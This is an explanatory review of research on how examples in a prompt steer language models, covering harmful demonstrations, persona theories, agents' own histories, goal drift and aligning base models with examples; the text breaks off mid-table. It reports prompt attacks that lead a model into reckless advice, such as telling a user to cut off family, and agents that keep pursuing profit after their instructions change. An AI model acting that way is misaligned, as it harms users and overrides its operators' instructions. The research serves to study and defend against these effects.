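A prompt full of bad demonstrations exposes the model to harmful text and invites it to continue in the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight answers that gave reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, presenting each set in two ways. In one version, each answer followed its question, and the prompt ended with a space for the next response. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from reference documents.

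The model then answered one of 64 questions on subjects ranging from philosophy to medical safety. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. The researchers used ten separate sets of answers for each subject, which gave 640 replies per condition.

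Some of the 64 questions were fairly close to the demonstrations, so the researchers also looked at a strict subset of 35 that left out everything to do with money, physical risk, medicine, crime or people in a vulnerable state.

| Advice in the prompt | Questions | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Financial | Strict 35 | 28.6% | 1.1% |
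| Sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Sports | Strict 35 | 31.4% | 1.4% |

The effect is nearly as large on the strict subset, so it can't be due to questions that happened to be about risk. In one case, a person felt isolated after moving abroad, and the model advised them to cut off all contact with friends and family back home. All ten sets of each kind had an effect, but its size ranged from 11 to 44 percentage points depending on the examples. Human raters who didn't know which condition each reply came from found a similar gap.

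### What turns text into an example

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, and Liu and colleagues varied these separately, using one set of financial answers.

| How the eight answers appear | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
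| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The effect depends on whether the prompt presents the answers as behavior to continue. The question-and-answer layout alone doesn't change behavior. The last two rows are less surprising than the first, because a model that obeys an instruction to imitate reckless advice will give it. In a separate test, safe documents of the same length as the harmful ones produced no misaligned replies, even with the instruction.

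The researchers also tested whether the source of the harmful text matters by placing it either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a tool (another program that the model can call). When instructed to continue the pattern, Gemini gave misaligned replies about half the time in both cases. Grok 4.1 did so 35% of the time for financial advice and 19% for sports when the text was in the assistant's turns, but less than 2% of the time when it came from a tool. The source of the text evidently affects some models and not others. Without the instruction, neither model gave misaligned replies more than 5% of the time.

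Several other models showed little or no effect. Grok gave misaligned replies 10.9% of the time after ordinary demonstrations of financial advice, and Kimi K2.5 responded mainly to demonstrations of false beliefs, at a rate of 6.2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies, but with only 32 replies per condition, a model with a true rate of 5% would also give none about a fifth of the time. A range of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap, even with up to 128 demonstrations.

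Adding demonstrations did not strengthen the effect on Gemini. With one set of financial examples, the rate fell from about 40% with two to eight demonstrations to 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. In many-shot prompting, more demonstrations usually strengthen the effect. The drop may be peculiar to this set of examples, or a long run of reckless advice may be easier for a model to recognize as something to refuse.

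Anyone who has to put untrusted text in a prompt can take the fairly simple precaution of marking it as untrusted in the system message, a higher-priority instruction from whoever runs the model. Liu and colleagues wrote attacks that told Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, and these succeeded between 40% and 56% of the time. When they added a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence, every rate fell to zero, though they didn't test attacks designed to get around that message.

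### Which character is speaking?

The persona selection model is one possible explanation. Marks and colleagues propose that models learn in pre-training to simulate many characters, or personas, based on the people, fictional figures and machines in the training text. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which answers users. To predict what a model will learn from a response, they suggest asking what sort of character would give it.

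By this reasoning, demonstrations in a prompt are evidence about who is speaking. Suppose the odds that the speaker is a reckless character start at 1 to 10,000, and a reckless character is four times as likely as a careful one to give each reckless answer. Eight such answers multiply the odds by 65,536, to about 6.6 to 1. If the same answers appear as excerpts from someone else's document, they are equally probable whoever is speaking now, so the odds stay at 1 to 10,000.

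The persona account explains both the gap between demonstrations and documents and the spread to other subjects, since a person who is reckless with money is more likely to be reckless with friendships. Retrieval by topic predicts neither. The persona account also predicts that a model may show traits absent from the examples if those traits tend to go together in the training text. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned in training to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

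The reason for a behavior should matter too. Training on insecure code no longer made models broadly misaligned when the user in each training conversation had asked for it, because writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

Some evidence comes from models' activations. Researchers have found that strengthening certain directions in these activations, called persona vectors, produces traits such as malice or flattery. Both training and examples in a prompt can shift a model along these directions. Other researchers found that emotional conversations can move a model's activations away from the region that corresponds to the Assistant, and that the model then behaves less like the Assistant.

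One of Liu and colleagues' results fits the account badly. If past answers are evidence about the speaker, answers in the assistant's own earlier turns should be the strongest evidence. But without an instruction to continue, those turns produced misaligned replies at most 4.8% of the time, far less often than demonstrations inside a single message. Post-training may make the Assistant's character hard to shift in an ordinary conversation, while a list of examples looks more like a document to complete. That would reconcile the result with the account, but it is a guess made after the fact.

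In a shorter statement of the theory, Marks and colleagues say they are confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure whether post-training also gives models goals that belong to no persona. They also think the theory could become less accurate as post-training grows.

### Could similarity give the same result?

A similarity metric can measure things other than topic. Suppose a model's metric adds 4 points to an example's score when the speaker is the assistant and nothing for topic, and the trained disposition has a fixed weight of 1,000. Eight demonstrations then have a combined weight of $8e^4$, or about 437, which is 30% of the total. Eight documents in their place would have a combined weight of 8, or 0.8% of the total.

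These are almost exactly the rates that Liu and colleagues measured. This shows that a kernel average could produce the gap, but it is not evidence for such a metric, because two adjustable numbers can match almost any two results.

The content of the replies is harder to explain as copying. Averaging eight answers about money doesn't produce an answer about living abroad, so the model would have to copy something more abstract than words, such as recklessness. But if the model gives most weight to examples from the same speaker and copies their general character, it is doing nearly what the persona account describes.

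Research on training doesn't clearly favor either account. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments that trained a model to misbehave while it played a persona, such as a competitor. The misbehavior spread much more widely if earlier training had brought that persona closer to the model's default one. For one kind of cheating, a measure of how far the behavior stayed confined to the competitor persona fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. Behavior therefore seems to spread between similar characters, which a metric sensitive to character would also predict.

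*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues against personas as an explanation of emergent misalignment in training. The researchers measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's activations. After training, models gave more malicious replies to questions closer to the data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used eight malicious demonstrations instead of training; the average correlation over four models was +0.43, compared with −0.75 for the trained versions.

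Li and colleagues appear to have measured distance from the insecure code in the training data, even when testing demonstrations, which were about other things. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the effect of demonstrations fades with distance from the demonstrations, so it isn't good evidence that similarity governs training while something else governs prompts.

A cleaner test would look for traits that the demonstrations never show. For example, a prompt could include the archaic bird names and then ask how many U.S. states there are. A weighted average has no source for the answer 38, but a model that had inferred that the speaker was from the 19th century might well give it.

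Researchers could also suppress a persona vector and see whether the effect on unrelated questions disappears while the effect on financial questions remains. In a similar experiment on the open model gpt-oss-20B, Liu and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that tracked the combination of harmful content and an instruction to continue. Weakening that direction reduced misaligned replies no more reliably than changing a random one.

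### A model's own history as demonstrations

An agent is a model that takes many actions to complete a task. Its earlier actions stay in the prompt, where they can work as demonstrations even though nobody selected them for that purpose.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its value in a list and added the value to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors didn't automatically cause later ones.

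Models' accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3, could handle long prompts and were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Their training may also help, since they were rewarded for success, which could weaken the tendency to continue whatever is in the prompt. Task difficulty also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models still kept a correct count when they only had to add one at each turn, under conditions where they had failed to keep a running total.

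Agents can also imitate their own earlier replies. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that a model writing a reply attends strongly to the words at the same position in its earlier replies. Attention to those replies grew as the conversation history got longer, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. The researchers then compared three ways of handling the history on eight tasks, including mazes and online shopping.

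| Model | Average score with full history | With the last six rounds only | With periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Periodic clearing lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then deletes all but the latest round. This improved the scores, which makes sense if the history mostly led the models to repeat themselves. But shorter prompts are also easier for models to use for other reasons, so imitation may not explain the whole gain.

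History carried over from earlier tasks can also be useful. According to *No Reset* (2026), agents that worked through a series of tasks put in less effort from the second task on, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could skip files they already knew without losing accuracy. But agents also reused their own scripts, including any bad shortcuts in them. On one set of programming tasks, every leading model did worse when it had room for a longer history.

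### Drifting away from a goal

An agent's history can also lead it away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set the goal of reducing emissions but told the models to pursue profit first, as a temporary step. The longer this first phase lasted, the worse the models were at returning to the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell ones it already held.

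To find out why the models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. The models mostly drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were imitating their history, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

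Newer models are harder to divert from their goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put seven of them in the same simulation with the goal of making a profit, and sent messages urging them to care about emissions instead. The models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

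In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the original instructions to favor low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude usually switched too when it reasoned before acting. Nothing in the conversation announced the change, so a model could reasonably have been confused, but in some cases its past behavior clearly influenced it more than the instructions did.

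Menon and colleagues found that a model's tendency to obey the system message over a conflicting user message did not predict whether it would resist drift. Models also drifted less in a simulated emergency room, where most recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The simulation had fewer possible actions and a simpler rule for choosing between them, which may have made the right behavior easier to identify.

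### Do good examples spread as widely as bad ones?

There is much less evidence about good examples. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the safe documents produced no misaligned replies, but even the harmful ones produced very few without an instruction to continue, so there was little to improve. In the running-total task, accuracy stayed higher with an error-free history than with one containing mistakes, but it did not rise above its starting level. Arike and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history than from its own, though the differences were usually not significant.

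Results from training are more hopeful. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text improved the finished assistant's behavior. Good examples can evidently affect behavior more broadly when there are enough of them and training changes the weights, but this doesn't show that eight examples in a prompt can do the same.

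If demonstrations are evidence about character, good ones may be weaker evidence than bad ones, because even dishonest people give sound advice most of the time. Suppose an honest adviser gives sound answers 99% of the time and a dishonest one 80% of the time. Each sound answer provides about 0.3 bits of evidence for honesty, while each bad answer provides about 4.3 bits against it, so it would take about 14 sound answers to offset one bad one.

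This suggests that the bank should choose demonstrations in which honesty is against its interest. If an honest adviser would admit that a rival's account is better 90% of the time, and a dishonest one only 10%, a single admission provides about 3.2 bits of evidence that the adviser is honest, ten times as much as an ordinary sound answer. Testing whether such demonstrations make a model more honest about unrelated subjects is hard with an assistant that already behaves well, because it has less room to improve than a base model.

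## How well can examples alone align a model?

The effect of examples is easier to see in a base model than in an assistant that already behaves well. If a base model answers like an assistant after reading a few demonstrations, the demonstrations probably caused the change. Since 2023, researchers have given base models examples of good answers and compared these models with their post-trained versions.

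### Examples picked for each question

In 2023, Han ran an early test of this kind on the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. For each new request, a program searched 9,716 stored requests and added the closest in meaning, about nine of them, to the prompt with answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then judged Llama 2's replies to 300 requests against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

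| Llama 2 13B | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 11.4% |
| Base model, about 11 random examples | 62.9% |
| Base model, about 9 retrieved examples | 78.4% |
| Post-trained version | 84.1% |

Random examples produced about three quarters of the improvement, so topic similarity can't explain most of it. Almost any list of answered questions shows a base model that an answer should come next.

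Han also asked the model to insult the user and swear. It sometimes refused and sometimes gave abusive replies, and the 70-billion-parameter version was just as inconsistent. Of the five closest stored requests, two were paired with refusals and three with ordinary replies. Han suspects this mixture caused the inconsistency. A weighted average would behave in much the same way.

### Three fixed examples

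*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) uses no retrieval and gives the model the same prompt, URIAL, for every request. The 671-word prompt contains a short description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three examples. One is about renewable energy, one about interrogating a suspect lawfully, and one about the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a list where it fits and a short summary. The answer about torture comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests alternatives.

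Lin and colleagues took URIAL's success as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier that year after training a capable assistant on only 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and post-training mainly teaches it which style or format to use. If that is right, a few examples of the style in the prompt might serve the same purpose.

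"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B token by token. The post-trained model wrote replies to 1,000 requests, and the base model then ranked each token given the same preceding text. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Tokens outside the top three were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

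This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base model predicted each token from the text the post-trained model had already written. Once a reply begins "I'm sorry, but I", almost any model will predict a refusal. In a 200-token reply, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and one of those could determine whether the model helps with something dangerous.

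Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the replies to the ordinary requests for helpfulness and four other qualities, and ChatGPT scored the replies to the harmful requests for safety, both on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Base model, retrieved examples | 3.98 | 2.17 |
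| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Post-trained version | 4.10 | 5.00 |

Retrieved examples made the model much more helpful but not much safer. With Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, URIAL scored slightly higher overall than the official post-trained versions. However, five of the six scores measure the quality of a single reply to an ordinary request, and the judges were OpenAI models grading a style copied from OpenAI's assistant. Human raters agreed with the automatic comparisons 87.8% of the time, but they may have liked the same style. These limits weaken the case that examples could replace much of post-training, though that was a reasonable reading of the results in 2023.

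### Gains that level off

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, each with a user request and a follow-up. GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10.

| Model | First reply: URIAL | First reply: post-trained | Second reply: URIAL | Second reply: post-trained |
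|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the post-trained version on the first reply for only two of the nine models tested, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second reply, it scored lower for all nine. Weak base models can't fully explain this, because the average gap was largest for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. URIAL's score on first replies hardly changed between Llama 2 and Llama 3, while the post-trained version gained 1.6 points.

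Zhao and colleagues then added more examples from a high-quality collection, up to 50 for Mistral 7B and 200 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores for the first reply rose but leveled off after 10 to 30 examples. Choosing examples carefully helped as much as adding many. Adding the best single example they could find to URIAL raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more raised it to 7.81, while the post-trained version scored 8.27. However, they had picked these examples for their effect on MT-Bench, and the gains on a second benchmark were less consistent.

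Extra examples keep helping for longer in classification than in teaching a conversational style. When Bertsch and colleagues tested models on classifying bank customers' messages, each new example could show a category, or a way of phrasing a request, that the earlier ones had missed. A conversational style is much the same in every example, so a model can pick it up from the first few. Further examples are unlikely to contain the knowledge or reasoning that would improve an answer to a different question.

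Removing the questions from the examples had little effect, which also suggests that the model was mainly learning a style. Mistral 7B scored 6.94 with only the answers from URIAL's three examples, 6.99 with the full examples, and 6.52 with no examples. But when the questions were included, mismatched answers did serious harm: Llama 3.1 8B's score with six examples fell from 7.81 to 2.13 when the researchers moved each answer to the wrong question. Random labels did far less harm in Min and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because a wrong label still looks like an answer to the question, whereas a mismatched reply shows an assistant ignoring what the user asked.

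### Sounding helpful without following instructions

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) divided URIAL into its layout, its description of the assistant and its examples, and tested every combination on Llama 2. The examples mattered most. The 7B model averaged 4.28 out of 5 with examples alone, while the 70B model reached only 3.81 with just the layout and description. The description mostly affected safety. Adding it to the examples raised the 7B model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 but lowered its helpfulness from 4.36 to 4.25, a trade-off the 70B model did not show.

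They also tested abilities that Lin and colleagues had not measured separately. These are the results for Llama 2 70B:

| Test | Base model | Base model with URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (%) | 42.2 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| Use of software tools (0–100) | not reported | 46.9 | 41.3 |
| Two-turn conversations (1–10) | 3.46 | 5.34 | 6.31 |
| Instructions a program can check (%) | 30.9 | 31.1 | 45.5 |

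The results on factual questions may overstate how much knowledge the aligned models lost. The test checked only the first sentence for the right answer, so a model that opened with a friendly remark could be marked wrong even if it answered correctly afterwards.

The last row, which covers instructions such as a length limit, is more worrying for anyone who wants to specify behavior. URIAL made almost no difference to how often the model obeyed these instructions, and the 7B model did worse with it (20.6%) than without it (26.5%). Examples of good answers can evidently make a model sound like a helpful assistant without making it do what the user asked.

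### How superficial is post-training?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether a base model can produce the same replies as its post-trained version, not just equally good ones. They tested 7B versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on two sets of open-ended questions. For each question, they drew five replies from the base model and measured how many words the closest one shared with the post-trained model's reply.

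When the post-trained Llama 2 answered the same question twice, its two replies had an average overlap of 0.34 for general questions and 0.36 for controversial ones. With the best prompt, which included a summary of the post-trained model's reply, the base model's replies overlapped with the post-trained model's almost as much, at 0.33 and 0.31. This shows that the base model could produce such replies, but not that examples alone would lead it to do so. With ordinary URIAL, its replies to controversial questions scored 4.00 for helpfulness, against 4.78 for the post-trained model's.

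A model may be able to produce a reply but be hard to steer towards it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures this difficulty by a task's complexity, defined as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance. It counts prompting as one way to find a short program when a model is available. For mathematics, translation and following instructions, pre-training made strong performance possible, but often only with a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. URIAL's text takes up roughly four kilobytes, so it may be too short to get a base model's best performance for some behavior.

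Other recent evidence counts against the stronger forms of the hypothesis. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models at different stages of training and intervened in their computations. Besides the format of the output, post-training had changed weights in early layers and how the models used the preceding text when processing the question, and this affected the quality of their judgments. The models still represented the text much as before, so the hypothesis seems to hold for those representations but not for the model as a whole.

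### The first ten tokens

If post-training mostly affects style, examples should matter most at the start of a reply, where the style is set. *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern by comparing a model's token probabilities with and without demonstrations. The probabilities differed a lot at the markers between question and answer and in the first few tokens of the reply, then became similar.

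Progressive in-context alignment saves computation by keeping the demonstrations in the prompt only while the model writes its first ten tokens. The software then removes them and copies the model's earlier activations at the markers into the rest of the calculation, much as a function vector replaces a set of examples. On Llama 2 7B, this was over five times faster than keeping the demonstrations. Against text-davinci-003, the model won 42.5% of comparisons with the demonstrations kept throughout, 42.1% with them removed after ten tokens, and 45.9% with the activations copied as well.

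The examples may still have an indirect effect after they are gone, because the first ten tokens remain and show what kind of reply the model has begun. The method often did badly on lists, though, apparently because the model needs guidance again at the start of each item. This could matter for the bank, whose assistant might mention a commission only in its last sentence. Good average scores don't show that the examples would still have an effect by then.

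### Safety and conflicting values

Safety seems to depend much more on the choice of examples than helpfulness does. Llama 2 7B scored 4.29 for safety with URIAL, but on the same benchmark it scored only 1.98 with the examples that Liu and colleagues wrote and 2.09 with their progressive method. The post-trained version scored 5.00 in both studies. The two studies used different judges, which may account for part of the gap, but examples that make a model helpful don't reliably make it safe.

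These tests also put no pressure on the model beyond the harmful request itself, so they don't show whether it would keep refusing a user who kept arguing. The sharp drop in quality on second replies is some reason to doubt that it would. Zhao and colleagues leave safety for future work.

Conflicts between values are harder still. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PICACO*, tried to get a model to respect up to eight values at once. Their program writes an instruction instead of choosing examples, and it looks for the instruction that maximizes

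$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} I(v_k;y\mid x)-I(V;y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the reply, $v_k$ is one of the $K$ values and $V$ is the whole set. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the reply reveals about a value. The first term rewards replies that reflect each value, and the second discourages redundancy. The program can't calculate this exactly, so it scores replies for each value and subtracts points for wording copied from a set of demonstrations. It then looks for an instruction that makes the highest-scoring replies more probable, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

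Jiang and colleagues tested this on models that were already post-trained, and had GPT-4o score the replies from 1 to 5. With GPT-3.5 and four Confucian values, the average score was 3.41 for the request alone, 3.62 with URIAL and 3.79 with PICACO. On Llama 3.1 8B, URIAL scored slightly higher than PICACO on the same values (3.53 against 3.47). But on 72 requests of less familiar kinds, such as creative writing, URIAL's fixed examples lowered GPT-3.5's score from 3.49 to 2.65, while PICACO raised it to 3.60.

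In the PICACO experiments, scores tended to fall as the number of values grew from two to eight. Some replies also earned high marks for a value just by naming it, so the researchers reduced the scores of irrelevant replies. They give sample replies for values that directly oppose each other, such as tradition and hedonism, but leave severe conflicts to future work. PICACO reduced harmful replies when the researchers wrapped requests in text designed to defeat refusals, but GPT-3.5 had already been through safety training.

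Developers don't rely on examples alone to align a model, even when they can change its weights. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model whose training combined a broad set of demonstrations with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The report explains that no program can easily verify helpfulness or safety, so the developers also used scoring guides and reward models checked against human judgments. The principles they wanted to teach were often in tension, for instance when safety conflicted with following instructions.

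### Models that reason before answering

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and examples can make them perform worse. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models worked solutions to closely related problems, with full reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On difficult science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by only 4% to 8%.

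Wang and colleagues found two main causes. When an example's wording resembled the new problem, the models treated the two as the same and copied steps. They also failed to carry over methods that would have helped. In one case, the example ruled out certain adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly did the same in a new problem that allowed two people to sit side by side but not three in a row. This looks like the worst case of the lookup account, in which surface similarity overrides the structure of the problem.

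The examples became useful when the models used them in two steps. A model first compared the example with the new problem and wrote down which ideas applied, then solved the problem using only those notes. A 7B reasoning model gained 12 points on AIME over answering without examples, while OpenAI's o1-mini gained 2.7.

These were mathematics and science problems, and the models are now old. Values also differ from solution methods, and reasoning could help a model see what several honest answers have in common. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a plain instruction to follow the values worked much better with o4-mini, a reasoning model, than with the two models that answered directly. Examples can still work in newer models, too. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, 16 demonstrations greatly increased the probability of the right answer on images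 that contradict what the models had learned to expect, but barely changed it on ordinary images.

### Which shortfalls come from going by similarity?

Some of these failures would be expected if the model relies on how closely a request resembles the demonstrations. A length limit is a small detail in a request that otherwise looks like the demonstrations, and a creative writing request may look like none of them. Second replies were weak partly because URIAL's examples all stop after one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each example, Llama 3.1 8B's score on second replies rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the post-trained version's 7.73.

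Lower-quality examples also gave worse results, both in the prompt and as training data. The method of picking tokens mattered a great deal too. With no examples, base Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first replies when it always picked the most probable token, but 1.78 when it sampled freely. URIAL raised these scores only to 7.00 and 2.39, while the post-trained version scored over 7.4 either way. Some of the success credited to URIAL's examples therefore came from how the model picked tokens.

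The leveling off is harder to explain. The model may have had nothing left to learn from the examples, or it may have been learning too slowly for the scores to show it. A kernel average also improves slowly when inputs vary in many ways. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with training favors the second explanation, or at least shows that the model could have learned more from the examples. With up to 50 examples, training Mistral 7B on them worked about as well as putting them in the prompt, and the trained model kept improving with up to 4,000. Training also improved second replies, even though every example had only one exchange, while adding the same examples to the prompt made second replies worse.

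With few examples, prompting sometimes worked better than training. Llama 3.1 8B did better with 3 to 30 examples in the prompt than after training on the same ones, and training needed at least 2,000 examples to match prompting on first replies. A bank with thirty good conversations might therefore do best putting them in the prompt, but with several thousand it would probably get more from training on them.

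## What do stated rules and reasons add to examples?

A bank with thirty good conversations can put them in a prompt, but it can also simply write down what it wants. Several things that demonstrations convey poorly take only one sentence:

| What the bank wants to convey | One sentence that does it | What it takes with demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|
| A rule without exceptions | Never reveal another customer's balance. | Every possible request, to rule out all exceptions |
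| An exception | Don't sell anything to a recently bereaved customer. | Enough bereaved customers to outweigh the ordinary cases |
| A ranking | Warn about fraud first, disclose commissions second, and only then be brief. | A demonstration of each conflict (45 for ten concerns) |
| A reason | We mention commissions because customers should know when our advice might be biased. | Cases where different reasons call for different answers |

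A reason explains which features of the demonstrations matter, whereas the other three give the assistant new instructions. A reason therefore also has implications for cases that no rule mentions. For instance, if the bank stopped earning commissions on mortgages, an assistant that knew the reason could work out that it had nothing left to disclose.

### Breaking a tie with one sentence

In the earlier example, the mortgage rule had a prior probability of 50%, the legal rule 30% and the honesty rule 20%, and eight demonstrations left these figures unchanged. Now the bank adds the sentence about biased advice. Suppose someone with the honesty rule in mind is 20 times as likely to write that sentence as someone with either of the other rules. Multiplying the honesty rule's 0.2 by 20 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 4 for the three rules, which add up to 4.8.

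| Rule | Before the sentence | After the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose commissions on mortgages | 50% | 10% |
| Disclose whatever the law requires | 30% | 6% |
| Be honest about any conflict of interest | 20% | 83% |

With the stated reason, the chance that the assistant discloses the bank's interest when a customer asks about her friend's advice rises from 20% to 83%. The sentence giving the reason is ordinary evidence, worth about 4.3 bits, but if it comes before the demonstrations we can treat it as a change to the prior. With the same demonstrations and a different reason, such as "because the regulator requires it", the probability of the legal rule would reach 90% instead.

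Si and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3 are the closest test of what stated rules and reasons add to examples in a prompt. In the post-trained model, adding a short explanation to each demonstration worked better than making half of the demonstrations unambiguous.

Stating a rule helps only if the model hasn't worked it out from the examples. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) gave models that interpret images five solved examples and asked them to state the rule behind the answers. They often couldn't, and in those cases a stated rule might have helped. But when the rule was about whether the top or bottom of the image mattered, Gemma-4-12B usually named it correctly and still answered from the bottom, whatever the examples showed.

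Newer models have a similar problem. In *ICLWorld* (2026), agents had to complete tasks under a user's rule. They usually identified the rule but often failed to follow it. GPT-6 Astra solved between 49% and 76% of the computer tasks, depending on which of three rules applied, but only 38% under all three.

### Words that need examples

Statements have the opposite weakness, since their words can be vague. A bank profits from nearly everything it sells, so if the assistant read "any conflict of interest" strictly, it would have to mention one in almost every answer. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to describe their own behavior accurately, makes the same point about rules such as being "good and respectful". Judges may disagree about whether a reply follows such a rule, but they should mostly agree about a precise one.

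Examples work well for showing where a boundary lies once the model has been told what the boundary depends on. Suppose the prompt includes a rule that the assistant should disclose the bank's gain only when it is large enough to matter. In one demonstration the assistant ignores a $5 referral fee, and in another it mentions a $20 fee, so the threshold must lie between the two. Three more well-chosen demonstrations can narrow the gap from $15 to less than $2. Without the rule, the model could not know that the size of the fee separated the first two cases.

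The most useful examples are often those where the rule does not apply. *MAC* (2026) describes a system that writes rules for finding private information in text. The system shows a language model some cases that the current rules missed or wrongly flagged, and requires each new rule to specify both what to mark and what to leave unmarked.

When Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash without such cases, on conversations in which it asked users to clarify vague questions, the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each conversation was reasonable by itself, but together they taught the model to always ask. The researchers suspect that a description of a trait should also explain when not to act on it. The description that worked best for them included such an explanation, though they did not test that part separately.

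Adding examples to an instruction doesn't always help, however. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), 12 of 20 models gave acceptable answers to very simple instructions more often when shown three examples, but the gains were small and inconsistent.

### When instructions and demonstrations disagree

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how many contrary examples it takes to override an instruction. A user asked for the same behavior in every answer, such as replying "USA" or translating each question into Russian. The researchers then inserted 1 to 50 exchanges in which the assistant did something else, such as replying "EU" or translating into French. They then asked a new question and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or the examples.

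They tested 13 models. In the table, each percentage is an average over all prompt lengths, and the number after it is how many contrary exchanges it took to bring the rate down to 50% or less.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Full reply |
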